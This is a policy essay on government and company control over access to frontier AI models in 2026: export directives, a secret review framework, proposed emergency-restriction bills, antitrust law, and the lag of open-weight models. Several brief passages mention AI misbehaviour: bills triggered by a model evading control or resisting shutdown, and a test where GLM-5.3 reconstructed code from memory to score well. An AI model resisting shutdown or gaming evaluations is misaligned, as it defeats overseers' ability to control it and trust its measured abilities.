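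A more basic problem is whether Fable's users receive an export at all. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code, and the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

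The government's best reply would be that foreign laboratories could distil Fable. The essay answers by comparing Fable to ordinary software. Engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program. Yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exempt finished programs, so the possibility of reconstruction has not been enough in the past to bring a program under those rules.

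Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", as Gizmodo reports. If he was right, Anthropic may have switched off its models to comply with an order that did not apply to most of its customers. Few companies with 90 minutes to decide would risk leaving their models on. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the directive on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew it a week later.

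Members of Congress also lacked information about the decision. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked who in the administration could decide to restore access, which is basic information that a model's users would want.

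### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to begin with a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer.

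OpenAI cooperated but objected publicly. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it loses money from any delay. It also reported that the model's hacking ability was below the "critical" level defined in OpenAI's own safety policy, but conceded that tests cannot capture every possible misuse.

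The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and company staff met with officials. On 7 July the administration gave what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls a green light, and GPT-5.6 became available to the public two days later. In an interview that Fortune (2026) summarises, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

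OpenAI called its participation voluntary, and no law required it to agree. There is no public evidence that officials threatened the company. But the government had just forced a competitor to switch off two models, so the request must have been hard to refuse even without a threat.

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

The order of 2 June had also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The White House launched it in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies and other organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

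The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* adds that, according to CNBC's source, the White House would approve which companies got new models under Gold Eagle. The article retells CNBC's report, which rests on two anonymous people, so it doesn't independently confirm their account. The account is plausible because the June order already let officials help choose partners, and Altman had described government approval of individual customers three weeks earlier. It is less clear whether a company could ignore an official's objection to a partner. If it could, the White House's denial would be accurate.

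Some of the criticism came from the president's allies. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, reacted to the release of Kimi K3 by warning that America would lose the AI race if it slowed itself down with rules that other countries would not follow.

On 4 August officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. The companies agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about its contents from people who were briefed. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Developers are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready for release. During the review, which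 can take up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the developer's employees have limited access to it.

Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. This makes some sense, because a review is of little use if officials cannot control who uses the model afterwards, but it also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Smaller American developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Only a handful of companies took part in discussing the rules, and for them, helping to shape a secret framework may be a commercial advantage as well as a burden.

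The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, and reported widespread confusion about it outside the administration. Organisations that want to join such a programme need to know how to apply and what to prove. Anthropic's own programme has faults, but the company has explained both since October.

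In December 2026 the government's role in access still depends on the June order, the August framework and the companies' cooperation, not on a licensing law. Officials also help review customers for the most sensitive tier of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. In the administration's latest talks with the companies, on 3 December, officials met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for internal controls and outside audits under a separate AI accord, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. Those measures may make the companies more careful with their models, but a rejected applicant won't learn from them why it was rejected.

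### Effects abroad

The June directive was a warning to users outside the United States. It came only ten days after Anthropic had extended Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that even allies can lose a frontier model overnight if the US government wishes. European leaders met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit that month, but they did not discuss the directive.

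Foreigners had even less recourse than Americans, because they cannot vote in US elections and their own governments had no formal part in the decision. The European Union's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them under published articles of the AI Act. RUSI contrasts this with the American order, which relies on a threshold that outsiders cannot see. But the EU's power to inspect a model does not help keep it available when the US government orders its developer to switch it off.

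Several governments and companies are trying to be less dependent. The European Commission has proposed a law to expand the EU's own cloud and AI infrastructure. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans what it calls a fully sovereign frontier model. In February, Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some of these projects began before the June directive, but it gave their supporters a much better argument.

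The directive may also have helped Chinese developers of open-weight models. RUSI expects poorer countries in particular to turn to these models if access to American ones depends on national security decisions. Those countries would still rely on gatekeepers in China for newer versions, as Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 suggests.

### Is government control more accountable?

A decision is easier to hold someone to account for if people know the criteria beforehand, hear the reasons, can identify the law behind it, and can ask an independent body to review it. The main American decisions of 2026 did very differently on these points:

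| Decision | Public criteria | Reasons given | Legal basis | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation of Anthropic, February–March | In two statutes | Four-page memo, written after the first two actions | Two procurement laws | Two courts, with opposite results |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | None | No details in the letter | Export law, in a confidential letter | Questions from Congress, one outside lawsuit |
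| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June–July | None | General security concerns | None; it was a request | None |
| Framework for reviewing models, August | Secret | General aims in the June order | The June order | None |

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was the harshest of these measures and got the most scrutiny. Hegseth had to act under statutes that define a supply chain risk, so Anthropic could argue in court that it did not fit the definition. Judges could make the government produce its evidence, and one found that evidence inadequate. Private gatekeepers face no comparable review when they turn down a customer.

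The government was least accountable when it made requests instead of giving orders. A company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge, and the customers who have to wait have no decision to appeal. Calling the process voluntary protects the company's legal freedom but can also shield officials from review. An organisation that the White House kept out of the GPT-5.6 preview had even less recourse than one that OpenAI turned down for Daybreak, because it might not have known whether the White House or OpenAI had refused it.

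Court review can also come too late. Anthropic obtained a preliminary order against the first designation on 26 March, 17 days after it sued, which is quick for a federal court. But the directive on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days and the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13, so even a quick order would have come too late to make much difference. A final ruling in the California case took more than five months. Courts are therefore a better check on lasting restrictions than on brief ones, though officials who expect a later review may still take more care.

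Elections cannot do much about secret rules either. Voters can punish a president for how the government handles AI only if they know what it did, and most will vote mainly on other issues.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes Trump on most issues, has made the fullest case against the arrangement in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the export controls, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. For example, an administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested.

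There is no evidence that either has happened. But on Pettit's account of freedom, people have reason to object to arbitrary power before anyone abuses it, and the administration's treatment of Anthropic in February makes the worry less far-fetched. Trump's opponents aren't the only ones who object. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also calls the arrangement de facto licensing, and thinks it may turn out more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

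The Center for American Progress concedes that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, but to require disclosure, allow court challenges and let Congress override the decision. Anthropic has asked for something similar, though it has an interest in predictable rules, having just lost its main products for 18 days. Members of Congress have since introduced related bills, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put civilian officials in charge of such restrictions.

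The administration argues that it has not created a licence. The June order rules one out, companies can decline to take part, and the White House says it does not approve releases. Supporters can add that both restrictions ended within three weeks, after government experts had tested the models or their safeguards, and that officials had to improvise because Congress had given them no law designed for the purpose. The lack of such a law excuses some of the confusion in June, but it does not explain why the administration worked on a framework for two months and then kept it secret from the people it was meant to protect.

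## The case for binding gatekeepers with public rules and appeals

Some people accept that a gatekeeper must sometimes refuse access to a model, but don't want a company or a president to decide alone. They want rules that anyone can read and an independent body that can overturn a refusal.

In June 2026 Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at RUSI, asked who sets access tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse excluded people have. She accepts tiers and thinks there are good reasons to vet the experts who use a model without safeguards. But she objects that "trusted partner" is a political status, and thinks it should be a level of access that engineers can specify. Information security already has principles for this, such as granting no more access than a task requires and ending it when the task ends. Hurel uses these principles to ask whether officials need the 30 days that the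 June executive order allows them to review a model, or whether that was just the period that could be negotiated.

Common rules could also protect developers. Without them, each developer bargains with the government alone, and one that the Pentagon has just called a supply chain risk is in a poor position to refuse a request.

Legislators, companies and a think tank have since proposed several sets of rules. Most would protect developers from arbitrary government decisions but do very little for a customer whom a developer turns away.

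### A standards body modelled on Wall Street's

In July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier models. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

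The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Any model that scored above certain thresholds on tests the body chose would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

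Google would presumably help pay for this body and have to submit models to it, so Hassabis is helping to design his own regulator. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would give the government a bigger role. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his preferred agency to the Federal Aviation Administration, because the agency could block model releases from its first day.

The administration considered a plan similar to Hassabis's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for a regulator under the SEC, according to Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. Officials later circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the effort has stalled.

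Hassabis's essay doesn't include an appeal procedure, although the law behind FINRA does. Anyone FINRA refuses membership or access to its services can ask the SEC to review the decision and then go to federal court. Congress could easily give the same right to a developer whose model failed the tests. That right would help a rejected customer only if the new body also took over vetting customers, since FINRA doesn't generally require a brokerage to accept a particular customer.

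### The EU's published powers

The European Union already has a law of this kind, the AI Act. Articles 91 and 92 allow the AI Office to demand information and evaluate models, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The European Commission can then order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and the developer can challenge that order in the EU's courts.

These powers answer part of Hurel's complaint well, because a developer can read in advance what officials may ask for and why. They are less clear in practice, since the code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. Hurel also reports that companies hesitate to open their models to the AI Office because it is also their regulator. The Act concerns the safety of models on the European market and does not oblige a developer to sell to any particular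 customer there.

### Emergency orders in two House bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposal from US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as evading its developer's control or helping someone build a biological weapon.

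The procedure has several steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide the case within 30 days of that request, show the developer all the information behind the order, and prove that the evidence supports it.
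3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings, and publish it with any necessary redactions.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

Congress would get a copy of every order within three days. The bill would also make this procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

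That is a great improvement on the letter Anthropic received in June, but it has two large gaps. First, a court ordinarily could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it. The secretary could therefore suspend a model for 45 days, much longer than Fable 5 was off in June, and let the order lapse without ever having to defend it in court. The bill allows constitutional challenges to the law itself, but apparently not a claim that the secretary used it to punish a critic, which is the kind of claim Anthropic won in California. Second, officials could avoid the procedure by citing a different danger. Lutnick's June letter, for example, relied on a rule about military intelligence.

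The other bill, Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply only after an incident, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing at least 10 deaths through unintended behaviour. The secretary of homeland security could then order the company to limit the model, switch it off or suspend particular accounts. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would be denied if the secretary had not replied after five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue. It would have to tell affected users about the order as far as practicable, but the bill gives them no right to appeal.

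Members introduced both bills on 23 July, and the FRONTIER Act went to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

### Anthropic's draft and the think tank's proposal

In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and that the bill's thresholds for harm were the same as those in the FRONTIER Act. Independent evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

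Requiring a judge's approval is attractive after the events of June, especially to Anthropic, but critics thought the company's draft bill made it too hard for the government to win. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who objected that officials would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The court would also have to weigh the harm to the developer, but the draft doesn't tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model on. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but saw some sense in limiting emergency powers that a president might use against a company they dislike.

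Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency and would rework parts of the bill. In the same statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the bill would leave export controls in place. If so, the Commerce Department could still send a letter like the one in June without going to a judge.

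The Center for American Progress would close that loophole by applying its proposed safeguards no matter which legal power a president uses. It would also extend them to open-weight models. This is the broadest of the American proposals, but it is an outline that leaves open who could sue and how quickly Congress would have to act.

| Proposal | Who decides | Legal basis | Published criteria | Appeal | Independence from industry |
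|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body's board | Voluntary at first, then a legal requirement | Thresholds on tests, some of them secret | None described | Mostly industry money, some independent board members |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | AI Office and Commission | Law in force | In the Act | Developer, in EU courts | Public officials |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Bill | Definition of catastrophic risk | Developer, by hearing and later in court | Public official; developers hire licensed evaluators |
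| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | Bill | List of incidents | Developer, by petition or in court | Public official |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Unintroduced draft | Thresholds for harm | Case starts in court | Judge; developers may pay evaluators |
| Center for American Progress | President, with a possible override by Congress | Would need a new law | Disclosure of restrictions | Courts | Public officials |

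### When competition law requires a company to deal

A rejected customer might also try competition law, which restrains dominant firms and agreements between rivals, but American courts rarely force a company to sell. The Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a private business may generally choose its customers, and the Sherman Act's ban on monopolisation has created only narrow exceptions.

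The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell its rival lift tickets, even at full retail price. The Court upheld the verdict against the company because it seemed willing to lose money to hurt a competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described that case as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It feared that forced sharing would discourage companies from investing and require judges to set prices and terms, which they are badly suited to do.

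These reasons apply strongly to frontier models because they are expensive to build. A plaintiff would also have to show that the developer had monopoly power, which is difficult while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another. A security vendor that competes with Anthropic's products might have a case if Anthropic cut it off after years of supplying it, but most rejected applicants don't compete with the developer.

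European law is somewhat more favourable to those refused access. Under the *Bronner* judgment (1998), a dominant company must normally share something only if a rival cannot do without it and a refusal would be likely to eliminate the rival as a competitor. But in a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's top court relaxed this test for platforms that a dominant company has built for others to use. An API open to outside developers looks quite like such a platform. The court also accepted that a company may refuse access that would compromise security, so an AI company with a plausible safety reason might still win.

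### Why joint safety decisions carry antitrust risk

The Sherman Act is much stricter about agreements between competitors than about a company's choice of customers. OpenAI can decide on its own to turn away an applicant. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed on a shared list of people to refuse, an applicant on the list could challenge the agreement as a boycott. Good intentions would not necessarily be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against one another on price because they thought cheap work would be unsafe. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous.

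An agreement to slow down AI development would run into the same problem. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs will need evidence of an actual agreement, because competitors can legally hold the same opinion and even act alike. Still, the suit gives companies a reason to be careful about discussing common access rules.

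A law could reduce the antitrust risk. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court exempted the exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust law because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising them. Hassabis's standards body might get similar protection for a coordinated slowdown if Congress created the body and a federal agency supervised it closely. A purely voluntary agreement probably would not qualify, including the White House accord of 29 September, in which companies promised common safety standards and audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

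### A hospital-software firm that needs access

Suppose a firm with twelve employees sells medication-record software to forty American hospitals. The firm has found a possible flaw and applies for Anthropic's Red Team Access to test whether an attacker could use the flaw to change a patient's dose. Anthropic turns the firm down because it employs only one certified tester.

Today the firm can hire a second tester and reapply after seven days. It can also try OpenAI's Daybreak, pay a security company that already has access, or apply for Anthropic's lower tier, which covers confirming flaws. Any of these may well solve its problem faster than a lawsuit. But if Anthropic has misjudged the firm, nobody outside Anthropic can correct the mistake.

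None of the proposals would change that. The two House bills, Anthropic's draft and the Center for American Progress's plan limit what the government does to developers, but here the developer made the decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have to publish a report on each new model's intended uses and restrictions, which might help the firm understand the rules but would not let it contest them. Hassabis's body would examine the model and leave the choice of customers to Anthropic. If the firm were in Europe, it could complain to the AI Office as a company building on the model, but declining to sell is not in itself a breach of the AI Act. A competition case would probably fail as well, because the firm does not compete with Anthropic and can try other suppliers.

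The proposals would do more if the refusal came from the government. The FRONTIER Act would allow the commerce secretary to restrict access for "particular persons or categories of persons". Suppose the secretary excluded all firms with fewer than fifty employees. The hospital-software firm could read the reasons once the order became final, but the secretary would not have to publish a provisional order, so the firm might wait 45 days to learn why it had lost access. Only Anthropic could ask for a hearing, and it might not want to fight the government over a few small customers. The firm could perhaps sue over a final order under general administrative law, and the Center for American Progress's plan might give it a clearer right to do so. If the government instead made an informal request, like the one that limited GPT-5.6, the firm might still have nothing to challenge.

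American law already has better models for handling refusals by private companies. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a bank can reject applicants for a loan, but it generally has to answer an application within 30 days and either give specific reasons for a rejection or tell the applicant how to get them. Under the Affordable Care Act, patients whose health insurer refuses on medical grounds to pay for treatment can appeal to an independent reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer. The reviewer has 45 days to decide an ordinary case and 72 hours to decide an urgent one.

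A similar rule for vetted access would require Anthropic to tell the firm that it needs a second certified tester. The firm might reply that it has an experienced contractor with the same certificate, and an independent reviewer could decide whether the contractor met the requirement. Anthropic could still set reasonable standards, but it would no longer be the only judge of whether it had applied them correctly.

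### Objections to public rules and appeals

Regulatory capture especially threatens a body that depends on the industry for money and expertise. The administration's July proposal would have given AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards. AI companies are also influencing legislation. Semafor reports that AI developers and advocacy groups were commenting on a Senate bill before its sponsors published the text. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* cites a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic then put the deal on hold. Anthropic wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks, which critics of the industry would welcome, but opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

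Private evaluators present a similar danger, because developers will be tempted to hire the most lenient one. Bullock thinks the government must license evaluators to prevent this. The FRONTIER Act includes licensing, but Anthropic's October draft does not, even though the company's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggested in June that officials explore it. The framework also raised the possibility of paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them to developers at random. These measures would probably protect evaluators' independence better than a rule against tying payment to results, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client even under that rule.

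Appeals also take time. If public models catch up with a restricted one after six months, a 45-day review uses up about a quarter of the head start the applicant hoped for. A hospital supplier with a suspected flaw would need something closer to the 72-hour procedure. Emergency restrictions, by contrast, may need to take effect before any review, because a dangerous model could cause harm while lawyers argued over the restriction. Mowshowitz therefore wants officials to be able to switch a model off first and defend the decision afterwards. That seems right for a real emergency, provided a judge can hear the case within days. Hurel concedes that standards bodies are slow, and suggests that governments and companies publish basic criteria now and leave formal standards for later.

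Some criteria must stay secret. If a developer tells a criminal group which detail exposed its shell company, the group will correct that detail in its next application. But most of what an honest applicant needs to know, such as the number of certified testers, would not help such a group avoid detection. In the harder cases, a reviewer with a security clearance could see the full evidence while the applicant received only a summary. This is worse than an open hearing, because people cannot easily rebut evidence they have not seen, but it is better than no review.

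David Sacks worries that strict rules would protect the largest companies from competition. He said that the low threshold in Anthropic's draft could cover much of Silicon Valley and harm startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned companies against using safety rules as a "moat". The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger because few startups come close to the thresholds for its most expensive duties, which include the continuing evaluations. Those duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

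High thresholds can also leave dangerous models uncovered. The emergency powers would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and officials could raise that number but not lower it. If better methods let a small company train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the commerce secretary could not use the FRONTIER Act to stop its release.

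## How far the leading companies are ahead of freely available models

The positions described so far differ on four questions of fact: how long the leading companies stay ahead, whether gatekeepers use their control to favour themselves, whether exclusive access to a model could turn into political power, and whether outsiders can check that a gatekeeper deserves trust. The length of the lead affects the other three. If anyone could download an equally good model within weeks, being refused access would do an applicant very little harm, and vetted defenders would get almost no head start. A lead of several years would protect people from misuse for longer, but rejected applicants would also have to wait longer for an equivalent model.

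As of 2026, most estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed models on sale. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure the lag in different ways.

### How researchers measure the lag

The simplest way to measure the lead is to take an open-weight model's test score and look up when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December nobody had published a better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows daily until a better open model is released, measuring it on the day of a release gives a low figure.

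Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoided this by averaging the gap over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its own index of many benchmarks and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

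By that lenient test, open models took an average of four months to catch up. The average lag rises to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher. The average gap was 8 points on the index, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI more than eight months.

Other researchers compare the length of the tasks that models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the nonprofit times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used METR's data to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. Mozilla estimates that the best closed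 models in September could do tasks that take an expert 8 to 12 hours. This method may not work for much longer, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

### Estimates for 2026

Government testers have concentrated on cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai published in June. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that job, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, but the result suggests that open models are further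 behind on long jobs than on short ones. In 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

AISI warned that these results could not show whether open models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 came close. Z.ai published its weights in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks without human help. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they do not say that the two models are equally good. Still, Anthropic had predicted in June that comparable models were 6 to 12 months away, so its staff now describe a shorter lead than the company expected. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's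 index and found a somewhat longer lag for the same model.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as a model from December 2025, but matched one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. CAISI had earlier judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another Chinese developer, to be about eight months behind. That is the longest of the main estimates, but it covers a single model that was the best open model only briefly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in visual reasoning, which Epoch tested with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

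| Source and date | Subject | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May | General | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, April | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
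| Raschka, 3 December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Ergo is the best American open-weight model, so an organisation that is not allowed to use Chinese models is about six months behind the frontier instead of three.

It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. In June the AI company Doubleword extended a trend line in *Prediction* and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Doubleword had also averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks and found it almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other tests it had grown a little.

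### What distorts the figures

Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests. Epoch reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and suspects that open-weight developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. If so, most published estimates of the lag are too low.

Models can also score well on tests by remembering answers. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which makes the planted flaw easier to spot. Closed models did this too, so the effect on the lag is unclear, but the scores are a weaker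 measure of the ability to find new flaws than they seem.

Distillation, the copying of skills from a stronger model, complicates forecasts of the gap more than measurements of it. The copied skills are real, but a developer that can no longer copy may fall behind. In September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. American companies have since made copying harder, and Washington has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The article reports that the lag could grow to nine months as a result.

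All these estimates compare open models with models that companies have released or announced. They leave out any stronger models that companies keep for themselves, so they may understate the companies' lead. Other errors make the lead look larger than it is. AISI, for example, thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

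### From months to a gap in capability

A lag in months says little about the difference in ability until one knows how fast models are improving. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, so that the best closed model scores *C* × 2^(*t*/*d*) at time *t*. An open model that is *L* months behind has the score the closed model had at time *t* − *L*. Dividing one by the other gives the gap:

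gap = 2^(*L*/*d*)

| Lag | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 6 months | 2.1-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 9 months | 3.1-fold | 4.8-fold | 23-fold |

Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months, so its figures fit the 5.5-month column. With a lag of 4.4 months, the formula gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. *Les modèles à poids ouverts chinois n'accusent désormais plus que 4,4 mois*, a French summary of Mozilla's report, quotes Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, giving the same ratio in hours. If an open model can do a seven-hour job, he says, the best closed model can do a twelve-hour one.

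If progress speeds up, the gap can grow while the lag in months stays the same, so a steady lag should not reassure anyone who has been refused access. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports a METR study which found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Doubling the speed halves *d*, which squares the gap, so Mozilla's 1.7-fold difference would become threefold. Across METR's range, it would be about 2-fold to 5-fold. This is only an illustration, since METR used a different index and counted some unreleased models.

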